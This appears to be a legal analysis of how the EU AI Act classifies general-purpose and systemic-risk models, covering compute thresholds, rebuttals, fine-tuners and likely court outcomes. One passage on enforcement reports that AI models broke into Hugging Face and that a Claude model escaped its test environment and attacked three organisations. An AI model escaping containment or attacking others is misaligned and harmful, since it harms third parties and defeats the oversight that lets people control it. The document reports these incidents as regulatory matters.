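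The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from 18 July 2025, replace this with a test that a company can check more easily. A model is probably general-purpose if

1. its developer used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it, and
2. it can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video.

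The Commission includes models that generate language because, in its view, language is what lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. It regards image and video models as narrower, but flexible enough to qualify as general-purpose.

The Commission's training-compute threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations is based on models with about a billion parameters. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the product of the parameter count and the number of training tokens. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the Commission's consultation paper had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because several of its smallest reference models came from academic groups or non-profits that built them only for research. Even so, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23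 and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

Two of the Commission's own reference models show that the test does not match the recital exactly. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations. It is below the Commission's figure but seems to meet the recital. The other has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 operations, so it is above the Commission's figure but below the recital's. A provider in either position has an argument, because the guidelines are not binding.

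### Narrow models above the line

The test is only indicative. In exceptional cases, the Commission allows that a model may meet both conditions without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting them. The short summary it published the same day, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), presents the two conditions as if they were conclusive.

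A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations meets both conditions, because it produces text and exceeds the 10^23 threshold tenfold. The Commission still does not regard it as a general-purpose model if transcription is the only task it can perform competently. The same applies to models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or write songs. Even 2 × 10^25 operations would not make the transcription model a systemic-risk model, because only general-purpose models can have that status.

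The difficult cases are in between. The same transcription model might also translate what it hears, summarise a meeting and answer questions about it. Each added function makes it harder to call the model "narrow", and the guidelines do not specify when it stops being so. They offer some guidance on "competently" through the example of a sound-effects model that can also produce speech. Its speech is inconsistent within a short conversation, and the Commission does not treat it as general-purpose. A task that a model performs poorly therefore does not count towards its generality.

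A model trained with less than 10^23 floating-point operations is also general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. This exception is likely to matter more as developers learn to get better performance from small models, and a company that relies only on the compute threshold could misclassify its model.

### High-impact capabilities and the 10^25 presumption

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the models.

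Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes high-impact capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure used to identify general-purpose models.

The systemic-risk category changes over time because it depends on a comparison with "the most advanced models". A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations might have been among the best when the EU adopted the Act, yet be far behind two years later. The Commission accepts that the level of high-impact capabilities is not fixed, but the threshold stays at 10^25 operations until the Commission changes it.

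Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The amendments of July 2026 left the compute threshold unchanged.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Companies plan and reserve computing resources in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training computation before the main training run starts. This means a notification may be due months before the model exists. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

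### Rebuttal, designation and reassessment

With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. This wording is very close to that of the DMA rule that ByteDance failed to satisfy. The guidelines add that the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The word "manifestly" appears in the DMA but not in Article 52.

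A provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results to support this. The Commission will also consider how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, so a provider has a stronger case at 1.1 × 10^25 than at 10^26.

Alternatively, a provider can accept that its model has these capabilities but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The Commission leaves little room for this argument because it refuses to consider existing or planned safety measures. It reasons that even a well-protected model poses risks, which the provider must keep assessing. This is sensible, because a company could otherwise avoid the duty to reduce risks by promising to reduce them. A provider might still argue that its model has very little reach, since reach is part of the definition of systemic risk.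 It would then also have to rule out serious foreseeable harm, which the definition lists as an alternative.

A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but it can reverse its decision if the facts change. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must let the provider comment on a draft decision.

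The Commission can also act first. It may designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences
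- benchmark results, including autonomy, adaptability to new tasks and access to tools
- the impact on the EU market, which the law presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end users

| How the model gets its status | When the duties start | How the provider can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| It meets the condition, and the provider notifies the Commission | when the model meets the condition | arguments submitted with the notification |
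| The Commission designates it under Annex XIII | when the Commission informs the provider | a request for reassessment, at the earliest after six months and with new reasons |
| The Commission designates it because the provider failed to notify | when the model met the condition, so before the decision | the guidelines provide no special procedure, and the provider also risks a fine |

Article 52(5) gives the right to reassessment only to providers whose models the Commission designated under Annex XIII. A provider that notified its model because of the 10^25 presumption has no equivalent right, even if better models later make its own unexceptional. It could still ask for reassessment, but the Commission would not have to reply under that provision.

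Outsiders may learn late, if at all, of disputes over whether a model poses systemic risk. Providers submit their notifications and requests through a secure platform, EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but does not require it to publish its decisions on providers' arguments. The only public sign of a successful rebuttal might be that the model is not on the list.

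### Which compute counts

Under recital 111, "cumulative" training compute covers the main training run and also compute used for other activities and methods intended to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". The general rule in the Commission's guidelines is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not have to count |
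|---|---|
| the main training run (pre-training) | safety tests and other evaluations |
| fine-tuning, which is further training for particular abilities or behaviour | failed experiments whose results the developer discarded |
| generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer rejected | generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| training other models whose parameters the developer merged into this one | training a larger "parent" model that this one learned to imitate |
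| | training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |

For the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, so the guidelines use two different totals with almost the same name.

Under the formula, pre-training a language model with 200 billion parameters on 7.5 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (7.5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold of 10^25. If the developer then uses 0.6 × 10^24 operations to generate private synthetic data and 0.7 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, the total reaches 1.03 × 10^25. This triggers the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, although no single step reached the threshold. If the developer had planned all this from the start, it should have notified the Commission before pre-training. If it decided later, the two-week notification period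 runs from when it knew that the model would pass the threshold.

One ground on which the developer could dispute this result is the margin of error allowed for estimates. They may be wrong by up to 30% of the reported figure, provided that they reflect the provider's best judgement. A developer that honestly reported 8 × 10^24 would still be within the margin if the true figure were 1.03 × 10^25. For models near the threshold, an estimate within the permitted margin can therefore fall on the wrong side of it.

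The developer could also rely on the phrase "prior to deployment". If it released the model at 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations and did the rest of the work afterwards, it could argue that the later compute does not count. The Commission disagrees, since it expects providers to monitor their total throughout a model's life. Its position is stronger if each improved version counts as a new deployment, because the extra training then came before that version's release. But that argument is harder for the Commission to use because it also treats all these versions as one model.

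### When a new version is a new model

The Commission interprets "model" broadly. A model begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the same provider later builds on that run, before or after release, even under a new name or version number. A new pre-training run creates a new model.

A provider cannot avoid its duties by renaming a model, and it has to keep assessing the risks as the model improves. But providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this later date to the model's whole life. A much more capable version released in 2026 could therefore also have until 2027 if it comes from the same pre-training run as the earlier model.

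Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, is hard to fit into the AI Act's compute threshold. The Commission lists it among the techniques that make it difficult to say where one model ends. A distilled model shares the larger model's status if it is treated as part of the same lifecycle. If it is treated as a separate model, the developer counts the compute used to train it but not the compute used to train the parent. A company could then train a parent with 5 × 10^25 operations and derive from it a model that took only 2 × 10^24 and performs almost as well. The smaller model would fall below the 10^25 threshold, so the Act would not presume that it has high-impact capabilities.

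### Firms that modify someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Act does not specify when this makes them the provider of a new model. The Commission considers that it does only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

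The threshold is relative to the original model's training compute because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute, but it expects the number to grow. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model needs to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, so is the modified version, and the company must notify the Commission and assess and reduce risk.

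A firm might modify a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, first using 0.8 × 10^25 operations and later 1.2 × 10^25. The first modification is clearly below the one-third threshold of 1 × 10^25. The second is harder to classify because the guidelines refer to "the original model" and do not mention successive modifications.

| Reading | Threshold | After 0.8 × 10^25 | After another 1.2 × 10^25 |
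|---|---|---|---|
| Compare each modification with the developer's own model | 1 × 10^25 | not a provider | provider |
| Compare each modification with the model as it was just before | 1 × 10^25, then 1.27 × 10^25 | not a provider | not a provider |
| Add the modifications together | 1 × 10^25 | not a provider | provider, with 2 × 10^25 |
| The firm does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it | 0.33 × 10^25 | provider | provider |

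The least attractive reading compares each modification with the model just before it, because a firm could then multiply a model's total compute in steps without ever becoming a provider. Adding the modifications together best fits the rule's purpose, since the Commission cares about how much the model has changed. However, firms would then have to keep a running total, which the guidelines don't require.

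The last row applies a fallback rule for firms that cannot find out or estimate the original compute of a systemic-risk model. They must use a third of 10^25 as the threshold instead. For any model above 10^25, this is lower than the threshold based on the model's actual compute, so firms have a reason to ask developers for the figure.

The rule also leaves a gap just below 10^25 floating-point operations. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, and an unrelated firm trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is enough for the presumption. But the firm used less than a third of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the Commission's test, and the developer did not do the extra training. Nobody would have to notify the Commission of the model. Had the firm used 3.5 × 10^24, it would have become the provider of a systemic-risk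 model.

It can be unclear who modified a model, because some developers let customers fine-tune it through an online interface while keeping the parameters on their own servers. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the parameters an important factor.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It chose compute because it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, and because companies can estimate it before training, whereas benchmark scores can be measured only once the model exists.

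The guidelines' own rules show the weaknesses of using training compute to measure capability. Two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly if one had better data or a better training method. Distillation transfers abilities from one model to another without repeating the compute that produced them. The guidelines also do not count lessons from earlier research, although these can make the next training run much more efficient. Compute is even less closely related to harm, since a very capable model controlled by a careful company may cause less damage than a weaker one that anyone can download and change.

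These objections are weaker because the Act does not rely on compute alone. It uses compute to determine which developers must notify the Commission and produce evidence, and compute suits this purpose reasonably well because it can be checked early and easily. It is less suitable for showing that a model is harmless. A developer just under the threshold has no duty to notify, so the Act depends on the Commission and its scientific panel to find capable models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations and apply the criteria in Annex XIII.

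The European Commission promised to review its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as technology and the market develop, and it may use benchmarks to assess generality in future. In May 2026, the July 2025 version was still the latest listed on the guidelines' official download page.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission, which acts through its AI Office, could not enforce them until a year later. Six days before its enforcement powers began, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the regulation made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. For these products,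 the AI Office will therefore decide the scope of both the model rules and the system rules.

The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Mätzler reports that the office had been very cooperative until then and now expected companies to have checked whether their models met the criteria. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their additional duties. The classification therefore already determines which questions a company has to answer, before any dispute about it reaches a court.

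The Act gives the Commission further powers to evaluate models, demand changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission must set the detailed arrangements for evaluations in separate implementing acts.

The first serious test concerns the exclusion for research. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the office's questions covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

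Lawyers quickly objected that the Act does not cover research and testing. The text of Article 3(63) supports them, since it excludes models in research or development before they reach the market, such as an unreleased model being tested.

The Commission also has arguments from the text. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may stem from their "development", not only from their sale or use. The guidelines count the period before release as part of a model's life, and treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others.

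The outcome therefore depends largely on which models escaped. If they were new versions of a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission can rely on its broad understanding of "model" and treat the tests as part of that model's development. If they came from a new pre-training run and the company had not yet used them in any product, the exclusion is much harder to overcome. The Commission could still examine whether the company's general safety procedures, which also cover its released models, were adequate.

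*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The people Bloomberg quoted thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

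### The first references to the Court of Justice

Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identifies C-806/24 and C-245/25 as the first cases before any EU court, as far as he knows, that directly invoke the AI Act's substantive provisions. Both are requests for preliminary rulings on Article 86, not on the general-purpose or systemic-risk provisions. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The woman in the SCHUFA case sought a similar explanation under the GDPR of how her credit score had been calculated.

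Smith thinks neither case can succeed under Article 86, at least for now, and that timing is not the only obstacle. Even a full answer would concern high-risk systems, which the Act classifies mainly by use, and would not settle the meaning of "significant generality" or "high-impact capabilities".

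## What the earlier rulings predict for disputes over AI model categories

No EU court has interpreted the AI Act's model categories, so a forecast must rely on how judges read comparable terms in older laws. The table has one row for each leading judgment of the Court of Justice or the General Court on a disputed term, threshold or exemption, except that the two Uber judgments share one. It leaves out judgments on procedure, such as those on supervisory fees, and *SABAM v Netlog*, where nobody disputed that Netlog was a host.

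"Broad" means the party was left with duties, liability or national rules it wanted to avoid, often subject to a national court's check of the facts. "Narrow" means it escaped them, and "split" means it escaped only some.

| Judgment | Disputed term | Outcome | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lindqvist* (2003) | processing; transfer abroad | split | publishing online is processing, but treating every upload as a transfer would be unworkable |
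| *Google France* (2010) | hosting exemption | split | a host must be neutral, but may charge for its service |
| *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011) | hosting exemption | split | promoting an offer costs a marketplace the exemption for that offer |
| *Google Spain* (2014) | controller | broad | complete protection of the people concerned |
| *Papasavvas* (2014) | intermediary exemptions | broad | a publisher knows what it posts |
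| *Breyer* (2016) | personal data | broad | the website operator had legal means of identifying visitors |
| Uber (2017, 2018) | information society service | broad | decisive influence over the rides |
| Facebook fan page (2018) | controller | broad | the company set parameters for the statistics |
| Jehovah's Witnesses (2018) | controller | broad | the community organised and encouraged the preaching |
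| SkypeOut (2019) | electronic communications service | broad | Skype was responsible to its users for the calls |
| Gmail (2019) | electronic communications service | narrow | the definition required a service mainly to convey signals |
| *Fashion ID* (2019) | controller | split | a party answers only for operations it helps to determine |
| Airbnb (2019) | information society service | narrow | no decisive influence over the rentals |
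| Star Taxi App (2020) | information society service | narrow | the company did not organise the rides |
| *YouTube and Cyando* (2021) | hosting exemption | narrow | only knowledge of specific illegal uploads counts |
| Lithuanian Covid app (2023) | controller | broad | the health centre helped to shape the app for its own task |
| SCHUFA (2023) | automated decision | broad | a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection |
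| IAB Europe (2024) | controller | split | setting the rules does not make a body responsible for all later use |
| ByteDance (2024) | gatekeeper | broad | weak evidence against the presumption |
| Single Resolution Board (2025) | personal data | split | the answer depends on who can identify the authors |
| Zalando (2025) | online platform; active recipient | broad | the site published sellers' information, and Zalando could not separate its audiences |
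| Amazon (2025) | very large online platform | broad | the legislature has wide discretion over thresholds |
| *Russmedia* (2025) | controller | broad | the marketplace published advertisements for its own purposes |
| Meta (2026) | core platform service | split | Messenger works independently, but the Commission's facts on Marketplace were out of date |
| Coyote System (2026) | hosting exemption | broad | ranking information by algorithm is control |
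| YouTube gambling videos (2026) | hosting exemption | broad | examining a partner's channel gives knowledge of it |
| Apple's app stores (2026) | core platform service | broad | the stores share one purpose |

Sixteen results are broad, seven split and four narrow. The 60% share of broad results is not a reliable estimate of the next company's chance of losing, because litigated cases are not a random sample. Companies rarely sue when the wording is clearly against them, companies that persuade the regulator never need a court, and national judges refer only points they find doubtful. The results are also not independent, since seven concern the word "controller" and each of those judgments built on the ones before it. The Zalando, Amazon and ByteDance rulings are still under appeal.

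The reasons behind the earlier rulings are a better guide to these disputes than the number that went each way. Judges broadly interpreted words that describe influence over an activity, but not where the party had little influence or where the text contained a technical condition, such as the conveyance of signals in the Gmail case. The AI Act uses both kinds of wording, since "significant generality" is as open as "controller" and a number of arithmetic operations is at least as technical as the conveyance of signals.

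The first opinion on generative AI points towards a broad reading, but it concerns a copyright rule. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, reports that Advocate General Szpunar would apply press publishers' existing rights to Google's Gemini chatbot when it retrieves and summarises their articles.

### Where the AI Act differs from the earlier laws

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) traces the AI Act to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for product safety, and calls the Act a hybrid because it also protects fundamental rights. Product safety law attaches duties to products placed on the market. This helps companies in disputes over when duties begin and who bears them, since a research model is not yet a product and a firm that builds on a model did not make it.

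The Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights favours the Commission. Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, note that the Court must read EU laws in conformity with these rights, and that the AI Act refers to them repeatedly. But Article 1 also lists support for innovation among the Act's aims, so an argument from purpose is less one-sided than it was in *Google Spain*. The same volume concludes from experience with the GDPR that some of its obligations are too broad, or are interpreted too broadly. The Court has not clearly moved towards narrower interpretation. It limited the definition of personal data in September 2025 but extended the duties of controllers three months later in *Russmedia*.

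The Act also leaves much of the detail to guidelines. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes them as a de facto standard for compliance, while BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025) points out that the Court can interpret the Act itself. The guidelines help a company that followed them, because the Commission would need a good reason to depart from its own text. They are less useful to the Commission when it has to prove a point that the Act leaves open. In data protection, individuals' lawsuits often led courts to read the definitions more broadly than companies expected. Such surprises are less likely with the rules on AI models, because only the Commission enforces them.

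The Commission can amend the compute thresholds by delegated act, whereas Gmail came under telecoms law only when the legislature adopted a new directive. This makes the thresholds easier to defend, because judges can answer that the Commission can update an outdated number. But if a threshold stays the same while models improve, providers can rebut the presumption more easily, because crossing the threshold becomes weaker evidence of exceptional capabilities each year.

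Finally, capability is harder to measure than the number of users. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office enforces definitions it has little control over, because even the meaning of "frontier" depends partly on the providers' own criteria. Providers also decide which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The uncertainty hurts whichever side bears the burden of proof, which is the provider above 10^25 operations and the Commission below it.

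The percentages that follow are judgements based on these reasons, not calculations from the table.

### A specialised model and "significant generality"

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the definition of a general-purpose model was heavily criticised as vague, and that the guidelines interpret it "in a more restricted manner". A company whose model only transcribes speech can therefore rely on the guidelines to argue that it falls outside the definition. Arguments will start over models that do several things within one field. Quinn Emanuel, a litigation firm, expects court cases over whether a model is general enough, since the answer depends on each model.

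Such a dispute could arise over *ESM3*, a model that generates proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that it meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk, but it is unclear how to read the terms "significant generality" and "human language". Recital 97 is one of the few places where "generality" appears, but it does not explain the term. Recital 98 supports including ESM3 because it refers to the number of parameters and the training method, not to the subject matter. The Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, also includes biological risks among its central concerns.

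The closest precedent is the Gmail judgment, which favours the maker. The German regulator had a reasonable argument from the law's purpose, but Gmail did not meet a condition in the definition. Article 3(63) requires a model to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, and a model can be dangerous without doing that. The maker would argue that designing a protein and predicting its shape are two parts of one job.

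The Commission's best answer is *Google Spain*, where the Court held that Google was a controller even though it did not set out to handle personal data as such. By the same reasoning, a maker's description of its model as a biology tool would not settle how the law classifies the model. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences among the inputs and outputs that the Commission considers when it designates a model. That would be odd if no model that specialises in them could qualify, although the legislature may have been thinking of general chatbots that can also process them.

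The maker of a model with one task will probably win a dispute over its category (about 90% likely). The maker of a model like ESM3 is only slightly more likely to win than lose (about 60%), because nobody knows how finely judges will divide biology into tasks. Evidence that the model works well outside its field, or that other firms have built very different products on it, would reverse this forecast.

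Quinn Emanuel's prediction of litigation is most plausible for large models, because a provider that successfully challenges the general-purpose label also avoids the systemic-risk rules. For a small model, the ordinary duties are light enough that a lawsuit could cost more than compliance.

### How a provider added up its compute

A provider might report fewer than 10^25 operations, or report nothing, while the Commission believes the true total exceeds that number. Article 52(1) allows the Commission to designate a model that presents systemic risks if the provider did not notify the Commission of it, and the provider could challenge that decision in the General Court.

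*Zalando* is the closest precedent. The General Court accepted that a provider may choose a reliable counting method while no delegated act prescribes one, but it let the Commission make the assumption least favourable to Zalando where the company had no data. A developer with good records of its training runs could therefore defend its own compute total, but without them it would probably have to accept the Commission's estimate.

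Meta's and TikTok's victory over their supervisory fees is the best precedent for a provider disputing its model's category. The DSA required the Commission to set the fee method in a delegated act, and the Commission lost because it had put an essential part, the method for counting users, in another kind of act. A provider could similarly object that the rules on synthetic data and fine-tuning appear only in guidelines. But Article 53(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt a delegated act on measuring compute for documentation purposes, and does not require it to.

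The Commission can show that its method has a scientific basis by citing six expert reports that its Joint Research Centre coordinated between September 2024 and June 2025, including one on training compute thresholds (European Commission, 2025). Expert support makes the method easier to defend but not binding.

The result will also depend on which computation the parties dispute. Recital 111 expressly includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so the Commission would probably win a dispute over either (about 75% confidence). The provider's best reply is that Article 51(2) refers to computation used for the model's "training", and that generating data is a separate activity. In the Gmail case, a recital did not persuade the Court to stretch a technical definition. The odds are about even for computation after a model's first release, because the recital refers to activities "prior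 to deployment". A delegated act listing which computation counts would remove most of these arguments.

### Rebutting the presumption above 10^25 operations

The DMA's gatekeeper rule is the obvious model for this dispute, and much of the AI Act's wording is close to it. The table compares Article 3(5) of the DMA and its related provisions, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, with the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 52*.

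| | DMA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notify | two months after meeting the thresholds | two weeks after meeting the condition, or after learning that the model will |
| What to submit | "sufficiently substantiated arguments", with the notification | "sufficiently substantiated arguments", with the notification |
| How often this should succeed | "exceptionally" | "exceptionally" |
| Permitted ground | the circumstances in which the service operates | the model's "specific characteristics" |
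| What the arguments must demonstrate | that the company does not meet the requirements for a gatekeeper | that the model does not present systemic risks |
| When the Commission rejects them | it "may" do so if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption | it "shall" do so if they are not sufficiently substantiated "and" the provider could not demonstrate the absence of systemic risks |
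| If the arguments are good enough | a market investigation | no separate procedure |
| Deadline for the Commission | 45 working days | none |
| Duties in the meantime | none | all of them |

The courts will probably interpret the wording that the AI Act shares with the Digital Markets Act in the same way, so the closest precedent is *ByteDance*, which set a "high degree of plausibility" standard. But that standard rests on two words, "manifestly" and "exceptionally", and Article 52 of the AI Act lacks the first. Advocate General Biondi reads "exceptionally" as describing how rare the exceptions are, not how strong the arguments must be. If the Court of Justice agrees, a provider could argue that the AI Act no longer supports the high standard. The Commission's guidelines do use "manifestly", but they cannot add a condition to the law.

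This argument will probably fail because another provision of the AI Act is stricter. Under the DMA, the Commission may reject arguments that do not call the presumption into question. Under Article 52(3) of the AI Act, it must also consider whether the provider was able to "demonstrate" that there are no systemic risks, which takes more than raising serious doubts about whether they exist.

The AI Act also has only one stage, so a model provider has to make its whole case at once. According to Wolters Kluwer, ByteDance argued at the May 2026 hearing that a company under the Digital Markets Act only has to cast doubt on the presumption in its notification and can contest its status fully in the market investigation. It is also unclear what happens under the AI Act to arguments that are well substantiated but fall short of proof, because the word "and" in Article 52(3) seems to mean that the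 Commission must reject arguments only if they are both poorly substantiated and unproven. Biondi's view that the Commission has to investigate good arguments would help the provider in such cases. The Commission could do so by using its general powers to request documents and evaluate models.

Biondi's strict view on late evidence is harder to apply to AI models. It is reasonable for a service that has operated for three years, but an AI provider often has to notify the Commission before the main training run, when it can only forecast benchmark results. A court would probably let the provider submit real results later, at least until the Commission decides. Otherwise a developer whose model performed worse than planned could not use the best evidence that it did.

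Lawyers also disagree about what the provider has to disprove. The presumption in Article 51(2) concerns high-impact capabilities, but Article 52(2) covers a model that meets that condition and still presents no systemic risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the whole category narrowly. It concedes that the words "any of the following" in Article 51(1) seem to make high-impact capabilities sufficient, but argues from the rules' purpose and structure that a model must also exhibit systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65). On that reading, the Commission would presumably have to establish the risk for each model.

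A court is unlikely to accept the narrow reading (perhaps a 20% chance). Article 52(2) treats a capable but harmless model as an exception that the provider must prove, and recital 112 presumes that a model above the threshold is a systemic-risk model. The General Court rejected a similar argument from Amazon when it accepted audience size as a proxy for risk. However, the narrow reading is right on a smaller point. Article 52(2) would be useless if capabilities alone decided the classification, so the Commission has to consider a serious argument that a capable model is not dangerous. The Commission's guidelines leave so little room for such arguments that a provider challenging a rejection could also challenge the guidelines.

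Companies have so far won rebuttals only before the Commission. It accepted Samsung's arguments about its browser without an investigation. After investigations, it also accepted Apple's arguments about iMessage and Microsoft's about Bing, Edge and its advertising service. ByteDance and Meta lost in the General Court after the Commission rejected their arguments about TikTok and Messenger outright.

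Bing is the most useful comparison, because Microsoft could show that Bing was tiny next to Google Search. An AI provider can similarly argue that its model trails the most advanced ones, and the text supports this argument better because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. The provider can also run public benchmarks on its rivals' released models, whereas ByteDance had no way to obtain its rivals' internal data. The parties would still dispute which tests count. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* quotes recital 97, under which a model needs further components to become a system, so a provider could say that scores achieved with search or coding tools measure the system rather than the model. Annex XIII weakens that argument because it lists access to tools among the factors for designation.

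The Marketplace ruling is the provider's best precedent against *ByteDance*, because the Commission lost that case by relying on old data. The Commission would risk losing again if it compared a new model with the leading models of two years earlier.

A provider whose model is close to the best ones, and who bases its case on its safety measures or small number of users, should lose, with about 90% confidence. A provider whose model is clearly behind will probably persuade the Commission, and if it doesn't, its chances in court are close to even. The Commission should win about three in four of the cases that reach judgment. The fact most likely to change the result is how far the model trails the current leaders on tests that the Commission accepts. The Court's judgment in *ByteDance* could also shift the odds if it lowers the standard.

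### A firm that modified a model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model will usually say that it is a customer, not a provider. Its best argument is that under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its provider, but the Act has no matching article for general-purpose models. Recital 109 fills some of the gap, since it implies that a modifier can be a provider and limits its duties to the modification.

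*Fashion ID* is the closest precedent, because the shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. The guidelines divide responsibility in much the same way, requiring a firm that modifies a model to document only its own changes. They set the indicator for a significant change at a third of the original model's training compute, so a firm that uses less has a strong defence.

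The Commission's best precedent in response is *SCHUFA*. The Court treated the credit score as a decision partly because neither the agency nor the bank would otherwise have had to explain it. A similar gap appears when a developer stops training just below 10^25 operations and another firm's modest extra training takes the model past that threshold. A modification that takes little compute can also matter a great deal, for example if it removes a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests.

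*SCHUFA* helps the Commission less than it first appears to, because the Court's interpretation of "decision" did not contradict any official guidance on which SCHUFA had relied. A company that modifies a model using less than a third of the original training compute, by contrast, could cite the Commission's own indicator. The Commission can also close most of the gap by designating the model as one with systemic risk under Annex XIII. That would not automatically settle who the model's provider is, but it would remove the argument that the Act does not address the risk.

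A firm that modifies a model using less compute than the figure in the guidelines would probably not count as a provider (about 80% confidence). Above that figure, the Commission would probably win (about 70% confidence), though the firm could still show that its extra training changed little. In both cases, tests of the model before and after the modification would be the decisive evidence. If a small amount of training had produced a large new capability, a firm below the figure would lose most of its advantage, because the guidelines treat the figure only as an indicator of a significant change.

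### An attack on the threshold, or on a designation below it

Academic criticism of the 10^25 threshold is common. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, questions whether training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for estimating a model's risk. It adds that one-dimensional thresholds depart from the Act's original technology-neutral design. Carey objects that sorting models into those with systemic risk and those without abandons the idea of proportionate regulation, and that the thresholds do not give clear guidance in advance.

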